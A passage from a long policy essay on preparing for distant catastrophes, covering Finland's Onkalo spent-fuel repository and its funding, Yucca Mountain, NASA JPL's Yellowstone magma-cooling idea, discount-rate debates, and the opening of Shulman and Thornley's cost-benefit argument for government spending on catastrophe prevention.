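Van Dantzig's method is harder to apply to rarer dangers. He knew roughly how much safety each metre of dike would add, but nobody can calculate with similar confidence how much a stockpile of food would reduce deaths after a VEI 7 eruption. A country that used his formula to prepare for one would mostly be guessing at the inputs. It could still copy the institutions around the formula: a legal minimum level of preparedness, a regular test of whether the country meets it, and a commissioner whom ministers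 have to answer every year.

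## Finland's repository for nuclear waste

Finland has built a nuclear waste repository that will mainly benefit people living thousands of years from now, whereas Dutch dikes mostly protect the people who pay for them. The repository, Onkalo, is a network of tunnels under Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki on the west coast. Finland plans to bury the spent fuel from its nuclear power stations there permanently. On 22 October 2026 the government gave Onkalo an operating licence, the first for any spent fuel repository.

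The licence went to Posiva, a company owned by the power producers TVO and Fortum. It allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s and then close the tunnels.

### Copper, clay and rock

Spent fuel contains substances that decay at very different rates. Caesium-137 halves every 30 years, so only a thousandth is left after 300 years. Plutonium-239 halves every 24,100 years, so nearly 6% remains after 100,000 years. By then the fuel is roughly as hazardous as the uranium ore it came from. The barriers at Onkalo should isolate the fuel for at least that long, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review*.

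The main danger is groundwater, which could dissolve radioactive substances and carry them up to wells and lakes. Posiva will seal the fuel in canisters, each with an iron core for strength and a copper shell about five centimetres thick to resist corrosion. Each canister goes into its own hole in a tunnel floor, about 430 metres down. Posiva drilled the first hole in August 2026. It is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide, and took about ten hours to drill, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026).

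Bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, fills the space around the canister. Water can hardly flow through swollen clay, so corrosive substances reach the copper very slowly, and radioactive ones would leave a broken canister just as slowly. The clay also cushions the canister against small movements of the rock. The rock, which is 1.9 billion years old, keeps the fuel away from people and the weather, and the groundwater at that depth contains almost no oxygen.

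Posiva's safety case, the body of evidence that the repository will stay safe after closure, must show that the most exposed person would receive less than 0.1 millisievert of radiation a year, according to Fortum's *Nuclear waste management* (2016). That is about 4% of the average natural dose worldwide. This limit covers the first several thousand years. Nobody can predict how people will live after that, so the rules then restrict how fast radioactive substances may escape. Neither rule gives people less protection because they live later, whereas a cost-benefit analysis with an ordinary discount rate would give a death 10,000 years from now practically no weight.

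Nobody can test a design for 100,000 years, so the safety case relies on models. Posiva calculated that 10,000 years of cold, dry climate would freeze the ground to 60 to 240 metres, and that frost would take about 100,000 years of that climate to reach 400 metres. The earthquake measurements in Posiva's application to build the repository covered only 1965 to 2012. Finland's nuclear safety regulator, STUK (2015), wanted more measurements because the safety case covers a far longer period than the data.

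The geologist Matti Saarnisto has dismissed all forecasts of the site's safety after the next ice age as speculation. That is probably too harsh, because the design has several barriers and its safety does not depend on every forecast being right. But the barriers are not fully independent. For example, meltwater from an ice sheet could wash away some of the clay and then reach the copper more easily.

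### Does copper corrode without oxygen?

The longest scientific dispute about the design concerns the copper. According to standard chemistry, copper hardly corrodes in pure water with no dissolved oxygen. In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported experiments in which it did corrode. He and his colleagues argued that copper can take oxygen from water molecules and release hydrogen, and they published further experiments over the next three decades.

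A shell five centimetres thick lasts 100,000 years only if it loses, on average, less than half a thousandth of a millimetre a year. At a twentieth of a millimetre a year, it would be gone in a thousand years. Laboratory experiments lasting a few years therefore have to detect a very slow process, and small measurement errors matter a great deal.

Posiva and SKB, the Swedish company that developed the design, rejected the findings, citing a repeat experiment that detected no corrosion. The two sides still disagree about which test conditions were right. In 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government to approve SKB's own repository only if the company supplied more evidence about the canisters. SKB supplied it, the Swedish regulator maintained its favourable opinion, and the government approved the repository in 2022. Work at the Forsmark site began in January 2025, according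 to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

In August 2026, STUK concluded that Onkalo met the safety requirements and that there was "no obstacle" to a licence. STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). STUK assessed the whole system, including the clay that keeps corrosive substances away from the copper, so its conclusion does not settle the dispute about how copper behaves in pure water.

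The licence leaves some room for a mistake. Posiva must submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years. It plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year, so no more than 600 of the 3,300 would be underground by then. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety expert at the US-based Union of Concerned Scientists, warns in Newswav's *In Finland, the world's first facility to bury nuclear waste* that "uncertainties" remain. According to OKdiario, these include copper corrosion, but Lyman still considers deep disposal "the least bad option".

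### How the producers pay

Since 1988, Finnish law has required nuclear companies to manage their waste and pay for it. Parliament has passed a new Nuclear Energy Act that keeps this duty and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026).

The companies pay into the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund. Every year the authorities estimate each company's liability, which is the cost of dealing with all the waste the company has produced so far and dismantling its power stations. The liability grows as the reactors use more fuel and shrinks as the company completes part of the work, such as digging tunnels. The company then pays the difference between its liability and its share of the fund.

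Suppose a company starts the year with a liability of €1 billion, which its share of the fund covers exactly.

| | € million |
|---|---|
| Liability at the start of the year | 1,000 |
| Cost of managing the year's new waste | +60 |
| Work completed during the year | −20 |
| **New liability** | **1,040** |
| Share of the fund, including €15 million of investment returns | 1,015 |
| **Contribution due** | **25** |

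If the company's reactors produced 10 billion kilowatt-hours that year, the contribution comes to a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour. The company recovers it through the price of electricity, so the people who use the power pay for its waste. In practice, the charges have made up about a tenth of the cost of producing nuclear electricity.

If engineers found that the remaining work would cost 5% more than estimated, the liability would rise to €1,092 million and the contribution to €77 million. A higher cost estimate therefore leads to a payment within a year or so, while the company is still earning money from its reactors.

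The liability is also undiscounted. A job that would cost €100 at today's prices adds €100 to it, even if nobody will do the job until 2100. €23 invested today at a real return of 2% a year would pay for it. This makes the fund safer than it looks, at least if the cost estimates are sound.

Finland's Nuclear Waste Management Fund held €2.6 billion in 2018, according to a presentation by an official at the responsible ministry (Väätäinen 2018). By March 2026 it held €3.0 billion, according to a ministry figure reported in OKdiario. One published estimate puts the total cost at €3.3 billion, including €2.4 billion to run the repository until 2120. The fund is outside the state budget, so Finland's Parliament does not decide its size every year, whereas the Dutch parliament does for the Delta Fund.

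If a company fails, the State has to finish the work and can use the fund to pay for it. The weak point is that companies and their shareholders may borrow back up to 60% of the money if they provide collateral. *Valtion ydinjätehuoltorahaston sijoitustoiminnan kehittäminen* (Liukko, Mäkipää and Kumpula, 2019) proposed this limit, which replaced one of 75% in 2021. If they borrowed the maximum today, €1.8 billion of the fund's €3.0 billion would be loans to the industry that the fund is meant to insure against. If a borrower then failed, the State would depend on the collateral, perhaps when energy companies were worth little.

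### From the timetable of 1983 to the licence of 2026

In 1983 the Finnish government adopted a timetable under which the industry would choose a site by 2000 and start burying fuel around 2020. At the time it preferred an international solution, but told the companies to prepare for disposal in Finland. The Loviisa power station, which used Soviet reactors, sent its spent fuel to the Soviet Union and later Russia from 1981 until 1996. A 1994 change in the law ended these exports and required the companies to dispose of their fuel in Finnish bedrock. Fortum's predecessor and TVO set up Posiva in 1995.

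TVO had already listed 85 possible areas and chosen five of them for preliminary studies in 1987. The choice was highly technical and provoked opposition in every municipality involved. The Nuclear Energy Act of the same year gave the host municipality a veto that neither the government nor Parliament could override. From then on, the companies needed the agreement of a local council as well as good rock.

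Eurajoki had hosted reactors since the 1970s. In May 1999 its council approved a deal under which Posiva would lease a manor house from the municipality and finance a new centre for elderly people. Posiva applied for permission to build at Olkiluoto less than three weeks later, and in January 2000 the council voted 20 to 7 in favour. Parliament ratified the decision in 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

Residents were much more divided than Parliament. In a later survey, 42% of them supported disposal in Eurajoki and 36% opposed it. Social scientists have also criticised the public consultation, because it began after the companies and the State had settled on deep disposal, and because Finland had few independent experts who could challenge them. The veto was still a real power, and it probably explains why Posiva negotiated. But it could not give a say to people in the distant future, who would bear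 most of any harm from a leak and will not benefit from a centre for the elderly.

The project also benefited people alive now, whether or not it ever prevents a leak. The power companies wanted to build more reactors, and a plan for the waste made that easier to defend. In May 2002 Parliament approved a third reactor at Olkiluoto and, at the same time, a larger repository to hold its spent fuel. Onkalo is therefore weak evidence that people will make sacrifices for strangers thousands of years away, but better evidence that a country can require an industry that is profitable today to protect them.

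Posiva received its construction licence in 2015 and applied for an operating licence in December 2021, hoping to begin operating in March 2024. The ministry first asked STUK for an opinion by the end of 2023. It then extended the deadline three times, to mid-2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*.

Posiva still cannot bury any fuel until it completes its tests and STUK inspects the facility. In August, Posiva was aiming to be ready by the end of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026). When it received the licence in October, it declined to give a detailed schedule. Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027, about seven years later than the government planned in 1983.

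Under the new Act, the government will take the first decision on whether such a project is good for society, and will only report it to Parliament. Under the old law Parliament could reject that decision, as it did with a proposed reactor in 1993. A company will still need the host municipality's consent before it can apply to build, according to Eduskunnan talousvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), a report by Parliament's commerce committee.

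### Yucca Mountain

The United States had far more money than Finland and still has no repository for its spent fuel, which now amounts to about 95,000 tonnes. Under a 1982 law, power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into the Nuclear Waste Fund. In return, the federal government promised to start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. The fund has received $62.9 billion, including interest, according to the US Department of Energy. It has spent $11.5 billion, including $7.5 billion on the first planned repository, mainly at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

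In 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain and to drop its other candidates, in Texas and Washington State. Nevada, which has no nuclear power stations, fought the plan for decades. The state vetoed it in 2002, but Congress overrode the veto, which the law allowed it to do by a simple majority. The department applied for a construction licence in 2008. Two years later a new administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress stopped paying for the work. In 2013 a federal court told the department to stop charging for disposal while it had no plan for a repository, and the fee fell to zero the next year.

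The remaining $51 billion is harder to use than Finland's €3 billion. The department can spend it only if Congress approves, and the fund is mostly government bonds, so the Treasury long ago spent the cash on other things. Finnish producers must manage their waste until the repository closes, so they pay for delays, whereas American producers paid a fee and passed that duty to the government. When the government missed its deadline, the producers sued, and taxpayers have paid them more than $10 billion in damages.

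Two countries are too few to show that a local veto makes the difference. Finland had other advantages, since it needed space for only 6,500 tonnes, its citizens have unusually strong trust in the State, and it found a municipality that already had reactors. The American experience still offers some support for the idea. In 1999 the United States opened a deep repository for military plutonium waste in New Mexico, where the nearby town of Carlsbad had wanted it. Money was available for both American projects, but only the one with strong local support opened.

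### Guards, markers and a repository nobody watches

The alternative to burial is to keep the fuel near the surface, where people can monitor it, repair its containers and move it. This works well as long as someone keeps looking after it. If the chance of getting through any one century without a serious disruption, such as a war or a collapse of the state, is 99%, the chance is 37% over 10,000 years and about 1 in 23,000 over 100,000 years. Finland's designers therefore assumed that institutions would eventually disappear, and the repository's safety after closure does not depend on guards, repairs or monitoring.

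The remaining danger is that someone digs into the repository by accident. Under American rules, designers can rely on guards for no more than a century after closure and must also provide permanent markers. In the early 1990s, experts advising on the New Mexico site proposed fields of giant stone spikes, warnings in several languages and pictures of frightened faces. They wanted people to understand the danger 10,000 years later, a period about twice as long as writing has existed.

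A marker might also attract the people it is supposed to keep out. Each Finnish canister contains roughly seven tonnes of copper, so a future society that understood only that something valuable lay below might start to dig. It is safer to bury the waste deep in ordinary rock, where nobody has another reason to mine. Finland also relies on records, and Posiva must preserve the essential data for the State to have after closure. Records are less conspicuous than markers, but they are useful only as long as somebody keeps them and can read them.

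Onkalo will still need working institutions for about a century. The licence runs until the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026). At 60 a year, Posiva could bury about 2,600 of the 3,300 canisters by then, so people not yet born will have to renew the licence, bury the rest and close the tunnels. If they failed, the fuel still at the surface would be the most exposed, because Posiva fills and plugs each tunnel after placing the canisters.

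### Does burial take choices away from later generations?

Some critics object that people today have no right to make such a decision permanent. Spent fuel still contains most of the energy in its uranium, and later generations might want to use it in new kinds of reactor. They might also invent a safer way to dispose of the fuel, or discover that the canisters are failing.

Burial removes these choices gradually. For the next hundred years Finns can stop adding canisters, change the design, or take canisters back out, though retrieval gets harder as tunnels fill. After closure, they would have to mine their way back in. France has gone further to keep the choice open, requiring by law that disposal remain reversible for at least a century. Easy retrieval has drawbacks, since open tunnels need pumps and guards, and somebody might steal the fuel to use its plutonium in weapons.

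Leaving the fuel at the surface also imposes on later generations, because they would have to guard it. A society able to use spent fuel in its reactors could probably dig it up from 430 metres, and a society without that ability would be much safer with the fuel underground. The objection is stronger for leaks, because if nobody monitors the repository after the 2120s, the first sign that a canister has failed might be radioactivity in a well.

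## The proposal to cool the magma under Yellowstone

Finland expects to fill and seal its repository in about a century, after which nobody will need to look after it. Cooling the magma under Yellowstone National Park, in the north-western United States, would take tens of thousands of years of continuous work. Four scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) explored the idea in a 26-page internal study in 2015, *Defending Human Civilization from Supervolcanic Eruptions*. According to Rossi's *Why A Far-Fetched NASA Idea To Cool Yellowstone’s Supervolcano Would Never Work* (2024), the study became public only after its lead author, the engineer Brian Wilcox, mentioned it to the BBC in 2017.

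### A shrinking ring of wells

The study proposes a ring of 160 geothermal power stations around Yellowstone's caldera, the basin that formed when the ground collapsed after an earlier eruption. Each station would have a pair of wells up to 10 km deep, ending near the magma but not in it. Operators would pump water down one well, let the rock heat it to about 350°C, and bring it up the other to generate electricity. The rock around the wells would slowly cool and harden.

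According to The New Atlantis, the cooled zone would advance towards the magma by about one metre a year, so builders would need a new, smaller ring roughly every fifty years. The study put the baseline cost at $3.46 billion. In a passage quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, it estimated that the system would drain the heat from the magma chamber in less than 50,000 years.

A rough calculation suggests this timescale is about right. The magma system fills more than 10,000 cubic kilometres, and cooling that much rock by 500°C releases about 1.35 × 10²² joules. If the stations turned a fifth of the heat they extracted into electricity, they would remove 17.5 gigawatts (GW) of heat to generate 3.5 GW. Yellowstone already vents about 6 GW, two-thirds of the heat that reaches it from below, according to Lombardo, in *NASA Engineers Want to Save the World with Geothermal Electricity*. If the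 wells replaced all the natural venting, they would remove 8.5 GW more than the roughly 9 GW arriving from below, and cooling the magma would take about 50,000 years.

At one ring every fifty years, a thousand rings would take 50,000 years. The oldest Dutch water boards have lasted about 800 years, so the Yellowstone plan would need an institution that lasted about sixty times as long.

### What volcanologists object to

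Mike Poland, the scientist in charge of the Yellowstone Volcano Observatory, told Rossi that the plan was like cooling a boiling pot with drops of ice water while the burner was still on. If the heat estimates are right, the wells would be more effective than that comparison suggests, removing heat about twice as fast as it arrives. But Poland is right about the burner, because new magma and heat would keep rising from the mantle, and the chamber could start to warm up again whenever the pumping stopped.

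Poland also called the price "kind of laughable" and said such estimates are usually too low by a factor of about 100. He thinks the wells would need far more water than the region has. In *Questions About Drilling at Yellowstone*, the US Geological Survey (USGS) says that minerals would quickly seal any hole drilled close to the magma, and that trying to cool or depressurise magma could make an eruption more likely.

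There is a little evidence on whether drilling could set off an eruption. Cassidy, Sandberg and Mani (2023), in *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering*, report that drillers looking for geothermal energy have accidentally hit magma five times, in Iceland, Hawaii and Kenya. They lost equipment but did not cause an eruption. Cassidy and colleagues warn that these small pockets of magma are probably unrepresentative, and we can't judge the safety of thousands of years of deliberate cooling from a few accidents. Only a tiny risk would be tolerable. If an eruption would do $100 trillion of damage, a 1-in-29,000 chance of causing one would add about $3.46 billion to the expected cost, as much as the project itself.

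The park's hot springs and geysers depend on heat from the magma and on the pressure of underground water. Hall (2018) reports in *Yellowstone Supervolcano Could Be an Energy Source. But Should It?* that a geothermal plant opened at Wairakei, New Zealand, in 1958 and destroyed 70 geysers and 240 hot springs. A 1970 law bans such plants in Yellowstone. The designers hoped to avoid the problem by drilling from outside the park, and a geothermal specialist told Hall that very deep wells at its edge could bypass the water that feeds the geysers. That might work for the first ring of wells, but later rings would be drilled further inwards and eventually cross the park boundary.

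The magma also seems unable to produce a huge eruption now. Eos reports that it would have to be more than 40% liquid to erupt, and that a survey published in January 2025 found every chamber to be less than 20% liquid. Deeper, hotter magma could reheat the north-eastern chambers, which are connected to it, but a member of the survey team expected this to matter on geological timescales. The USGS thinks Yellowstone may never have another super-eruption.

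Wilcox and his critics disagree less than the headlines suggested. The volcanologist Klemetti (2017) called the supposed plan "pure science fiction" in *No, NASA Isn't Going to Drill to Stop Yellowstone from Erupting*. Wilcox called it a thought experiment, and the study concluded that scientists needed to learn much more about these eruptions before anyone tried to prevent one.

### How much of the danger is at Yellowstone?

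Yellowstone's three caldera-forming eruptions happened about 2.1 million, 1.3 million and 640,000 years ago. The two gaps average 730,000 years, which suggests an annual probability of 1 in 730,000. An eruption requires enough liquid magma and enough pressure, however long ago the last one happened, so the volcano is not "overdue". Because both are lacking today, the true annual probability for the next few centuries is probably lower.

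Super-eruptions happen somewhere in the world about once every 17,000 years, on the central estimate given earlier. Yellowstone, one of about twenty known supervolcanoes, would account for only about 2% of them, so even a perfect cooling system there would leave almost all of the global risk.

The USGS seems too relaxed when it suggests that the world may not see another super-eruption for a hundred thousand years. If one occurs every 17,000 years on average, the chance of such a long gap is 0.3%. Even at the lowest rate within the 95% confidence interval, the chance is only about 12%.

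### $100 trillion in the distant future

Suppose a super-eruption at Yellowstone would cost the world $100 trillion, a little less than it produces in a year. Nobody knows the true figure, though Poland argues in a USGS column that humanity would survive. The table shows the present value of avoiding that loss.

| Discount rate | Loss avoided in 500 years | Loss avoided in 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|
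| 1% | $691 billion | $0.000000025 |
| 3% | $38 million | $6.5 × 10⁻⁵¹ |

Raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% divides the present value of preventing a loss in 500 years by about 18,000. Even at 1%, a year of world output 5,000 years from now is worth a tiny fraction of a cent today.

Nobody knows when an eruption would come. If the chance is 1 in 730,000 a year, the expected loss is about $137 million a year. Ending the danger at once would be worth $4.6 billion at a discount rate of 3%, more than the study's cost estimate. But if the cooling reduced the danger evenly over 50,000 years, the present value of the added safety would be about $28 million at a rate of 1% and $3 million at 3%, less than a hundredth of the estimated cost in either case.

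Without discounting, the expected benefit would instead exceed the cost. The benefit over the 50,000 years would be about $3.4 trillion, while all thousand rings would cost about $1.7 trillion if the first costs $3.46 billion and later ones cost less as they shrink.

### Do later people count for less?

Economists usually break the discount rate into parts with the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

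*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. The term *δ* reduces the weight of later benefits only because they come later. With *δ* at 1%, *η* at 1 and *g* at 2%, the discount rate is 3%.

The growth term makes sense over a few decades but not over millennia. At 2% a year for 5,000 years, people would become 10⁴³ times as rich, which is hard to believe. A catastrophe might also leave its victims poorer than people are today, in which case help would be worth more to them. If growth eventually stops, *ηg* falls to zero, leaving only *δ*.

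González-Ricoy's other reason for discounting, that the money could earn a return elsewhere, also weakens with time. In principle, $38 million invested at 3% would grow to $100 trillion in 500 years and could compensate the victims. But somebody would have to keep it invested for five centuries, and after a global harvest failure there might be too little food for the fund to buy.

The dispute over very distant harms is therefore mostly about *δ*. Ramsey set it to zero in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". On this view, a death is equally bad whenever it happens, and someone's date of birth is no better a reason to neglect them than their place of birth. Finland's radiation limits follow the same principle.

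The main objection is that a *δ* of zero can require too much sacrifice from people alive now. It would justify giving up half of this year's income to raise everyone's income by a hundredth of one percent for the next ten thousand years. Economists such as Kenneth Arrow concluded that people may reasonably give some priority to themselves and their contemporaries, as they do to their own children. Others think a government should use the rate implied by how its citizens save and borrow. But those choices show how people trade off earlier and later parts of their own lives, which is weak evidence about what they owe to strangers.

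Economists who value all generations equally usually still discount for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government set *δ* at 0.1% a year for this reason. The superforecasters' median forecast of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.013% a year, and the experts' 6% to about 0.08%. With no growth and a *δ* of 0.1%, avoiding the $100 trillion loss would be worth $61 trillion today if it came in 500 years and $676 billion if it came in 5,000.

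### Rates that fall with time

Martin Weitzman, an American economist, found a way to give the distant future more weight without first settling the ethical dispute. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) starts from the fact that nobody knows the right discount rate. If 1% and 3% are equally likely, the correct procedure is to calculate the present value at each rate and average the results, rather than use the average rate of 2%. For the loss in 500 years, the average of $691 billion and $38 million is about $345 billion, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.14%.

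Over 30 years, the same method gives 1.85%. The rate falls over longer periods because distant benefits are worth almost nothing at 3%, so nearly all of their average value comes from the 1% case. This happens only if the uncertain rate is a lasting one. If the rate instead switched randomly between 1% and 3% every year, the high and low years would roughly cancel out, and the average would stay near 2%.

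Britain's Treasury adopted falling discount rates in 2003. Its Green Book, the official guide to judging public spending, sets the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years and lowers it in steps to 1% for anything beyond 300 years. The initial rate combines 2% for growth, 0.5% for impatience and 1% for the risk of catastrophes and other disruptions.

American guidance has changed more often. In 2023 the White House budget office introduced a discount rate of 2%, with lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to restore the guidance of 2003, which uses 3% and 7%. Under that guidance, officials can add a calculation with a lower rate when a rule affects later generations, but they don't have to.

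The loss in 500 years is worth about $19 billion today under the British schedule, and $38 million or 20 cents under the American rates, depending on which is used. But the loss in 5,000 years is worth less than a billionth of a dollar even under the British schedule, because discounting at even 1% a year leaves almost nothing after that long. An official who followed either government's rules would reject any project whose benefits came that late.

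### Can electricity pay for it?

Wilcox and colleagues therefore needed a benefit that would come sooner. They considered it "quite plausible" that electricity sales would make the project self-supporting after an initial investment. Wilcox told the BBC that the stations could sell power at about ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

An output of 3.5 GW is about 31 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth $3.1 billion at that price. The stations would earn back their estimated construction cost of $3.46 billion in little more than a year, ignoring running costs. If they were that profitable, investors would be pressing for permission to build them, so the estimate is probably far too low. *Powering the AI Revolution*, a report by the geothermal advocacy group Project InnerSpace, puts the cost of a 30% tax credit for a 1 GW plant at $2.6 billion. That implies a construction cost of $8.7 billion per gigawatt,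 or about $30 billion for Yellowstone.

| Possible cost | Source of the figure | Worth building if fifty years of sales must return 3%? | If they must return 8%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.46 billion | JPL study | Yes | Yes |
| $30 billion | Project InnerSpace's cost per gigawatt | Yes | Barely |
| $346 billion | Poland's factor of 100 | No | No |

The break-even costs are about $79 billion at a 3% discount rate and $37 billion at 8%, before any spending on repairs, staff or water. Estimates of the output also vary. Hall gives 5 GW. Lombardo thinks a billion kilowatt-hours a year is conceivable, which is a thirtieth of what 3.5 GW would produce, and expects a payback period of about thirty years.

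Even a profitable power station might not cool the volcano for long. A power company wants rock that stays hot, but the safety plan requires the company to use up the heat and keep drilling towards the centre. Wilcox acknowledged that companies would need incentives to drill deeper than usual. They could also find hot rock elsewhere. Jeff Tester, an energy engineer at Cornell University, points out in National Geographic's *Episode 27* (2022) that geothermal energy does not require a supervolcano, and that much cooler rock can heat homes.

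Profit and safety are more compatible at Lake Kivu, on the border between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Gas dissolved in its deep water could burst out and suffocate people nearby. Companies extract the methane and sell it, and Cassidy and colleagues say the gas could be worth $42 billion over fifty years. The methane is part of the hazard, so extracting it makes the lake safer. At Yellowstone, selling electricity might pay for the first ring, but it gives no one a reason to keep building until the thousandth.

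### Cheaper ways to reduce the harm

Denkenberger and Blair (2018), in *Interventions that May Prevent or Mollify Supervolcanic Eruptions*, list 64 ways to prevent or weaken a super-eruption and assess 38 of them. They favour two that would press down on the magma with extra weight. They estimate, to within a factor of ten, that a year's work on water dams or fifteen years of piling up soil could delay an eruption by a century.

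Delaying an eruption is surprisingly valuable if the delay starts soon. If a dam at Yellowstone removed the danger for the next hundred years, the benefit would be worth about $4.3 billion, discounted at 3%, over a thousand times the benefit of the slow cooling. But nobody has tested either method on a volcano, Denkenberger and Blair leave the costs for later work, and the water or soil would cover part of the park. In an online post about the paper, Denkenberger concedes that prevention may be less cost-effective than other forms of protection, which would already avert most of the damage.

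The volcanologists Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argue for better monitoring and preparation. They put the chance of a magnitude-7 eruption, about as large as Tambora's, at one in six per century, or one eruption every 550 years. That rate is within the range Newhall and colleagues gave and over a thousand times the rate of super-eruptions at Yellowstone. Cassidy and Mani (2025), in *Introducing: the Global Volcano Risk Alliance charity*, also warn that such an eruption may come from a volcano that few people are watching. About 90% of eruptions one grade below Tambora's followed at least a century of quiet.

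Cassidy thinks scientists could probably use ground instruments and dedicated satellites to forecast a large eruption days or weeks ahead, though not its size. Nobody has monitored a volcano before a magnitude-7 eruption, so this is an informed guess. A forecast would let people leave, but it would not stop the gases from cooling the climate, so protecting harvests and food supplies requires separate plans.

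Monitoring can still be worth paying for because it costs so little. If a magnitude-7 eruption would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $1.8 billion a year, and reducing that loss by 1% would be worth $18 million a year.

### What governments spent in 2025 and 2026

The USGS programme that monitors some 170 potentially active American volcanoes received $37.5 million in each of these years, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior (2026). This is about an eighth of what Congress gave one asteroid telescope for 2026. The $3.46 billion for Yellowstone would fund the programme for 92 years at that rate.

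For 2027 the White House requested $29.5 million. Most of the cut would fall on assessments of each volcano's hazards, and the national early-warning system would lose $2 million. Congress's authorisation of funding for that system expired in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hawaii's Active Volcanoes*. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that the White House requested $137 million for all USGS work on natural hazards, down from $200 million in 2026, and that a House committee recommended $186 million in June 2026. The Senate had not yet published its figures.

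Poorer countries have depended on the Volcano Disaster Assistance Program, the only international team that helps governments respond to volcanic crises. USGS and the American aid agency USAID founded it after mudflows from a Colombian volcano killed more than 23,000 people in 1985. In over 35 years it responded to more than 70 major crises with just over $56 million from USAID, or about $1.6 million a year (*Volcano Disaster Assistance Program*, USAID, 2022). The Trump administration's cuts put the partnership in doubt in February 2025 (*Has Trump’s downsizing hit the volcano warning program?*, Doyle, 2025).

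Private money is even scarcer. Cassidy and Mani's charity had raised £92,000 in cash and donated services by late 2025, and was seeking £85,400 for 2026. The largest item was £35,000 to teach Indonesian schools how to prepare.

### When to wait and when to start

Waiting is worthwhile when the danger is small in the meantime and research could prevent an expensive mistake. Suppose ten years of research would show for certain whether cooling works. Without discounting, a ten-year delay gives up ten years of eventual protection, worth $1.37 billion if the method works. Starting now wastes $3.46 billion if the method fails. Waiting is then better unless the method has more than about a 72% chance of success, and volcanologists think the chance is far lower. So even someone who gives future people full weight should not start drilling yet, and the risk of triggering an eruption is another reason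 to wait.

Small experiments can reduce the uncertainty. In 1986 Lake Nyos in Cameroon released a cloud of carbon dioxide that killed 1,700 people. Engineers first showed with a garden hose that gas-rich water from the bottom of such a lake would keep rising through a pipe by itself. They then added more and wider pipes, and by 2018 they had removed the gas from Nyos and a neighbouring lake. Cassidy and colleagues treat this as a model for any future work on volcanoes. They oppose large interventions for now but want research into them, partly because a government facing an imminent eruption might otherwise panic and try something untested.

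Every generation can use the same argument to wait another ten years. Dutch planners solve this by agreeing in advance which measurements will trigger the next decision. Yellowstone's scientists could do the same with the share of liquid in the magma, but only if it rises slowly enough. Wilcox said that cooling would have essentially no effect on an eruption due within a few human lifetimes. The trigger would therefore have to come thousands of years before the eruption, and nobody knows whether the share of liquid would rise that early.

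Monitoring is different because a magnitude-7 eruption could come next year, and the equipment is also useful for smaller eruptions, which happen much more often. It takes time to learn what is normal for a volcano, so if instruments are installed only after it becomes restless, there are no earlier readings for comparison. Upkeep matters as much as an early start. After an eruption in 1919 sent deadly mudflows down Mount Kelud in Indonesia, engineers dug tunnels to drain its crater lake, and the mudflows were much smaller when it erupted again in 1951. But that eruption blocked the tunnels and deepened the crater, the lake refilled, and mudflows killed 300 people in 1966.

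## How much a government should pay: Shulman and Thornley's calculation

The benefits of cooling Yellowstone would go almost entirely to people not yet born, so the choice of discount rate decided whether the project was worth its cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley largely avoid the dispute over discount rates by looking only ten years ahead. They argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations do not matter at all. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

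### The calculation step by step

The value of a statistical life measures what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not what any particular person's life is worth. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. Economists infer such sums from surveys, from spending on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms, and from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

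Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chances over the next century at 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, or 1.85% in a decade. At that rate, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

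Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. About 94% of the itemised cost is for pandemic defences, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network to search waste water for new pathogens. They allow up to $10 billion each for reducing the risks from nuclear weapons and AI. They assume the whole programme would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

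| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9, the share of humanity killed | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved on average | × 330 million people | 181,500 |
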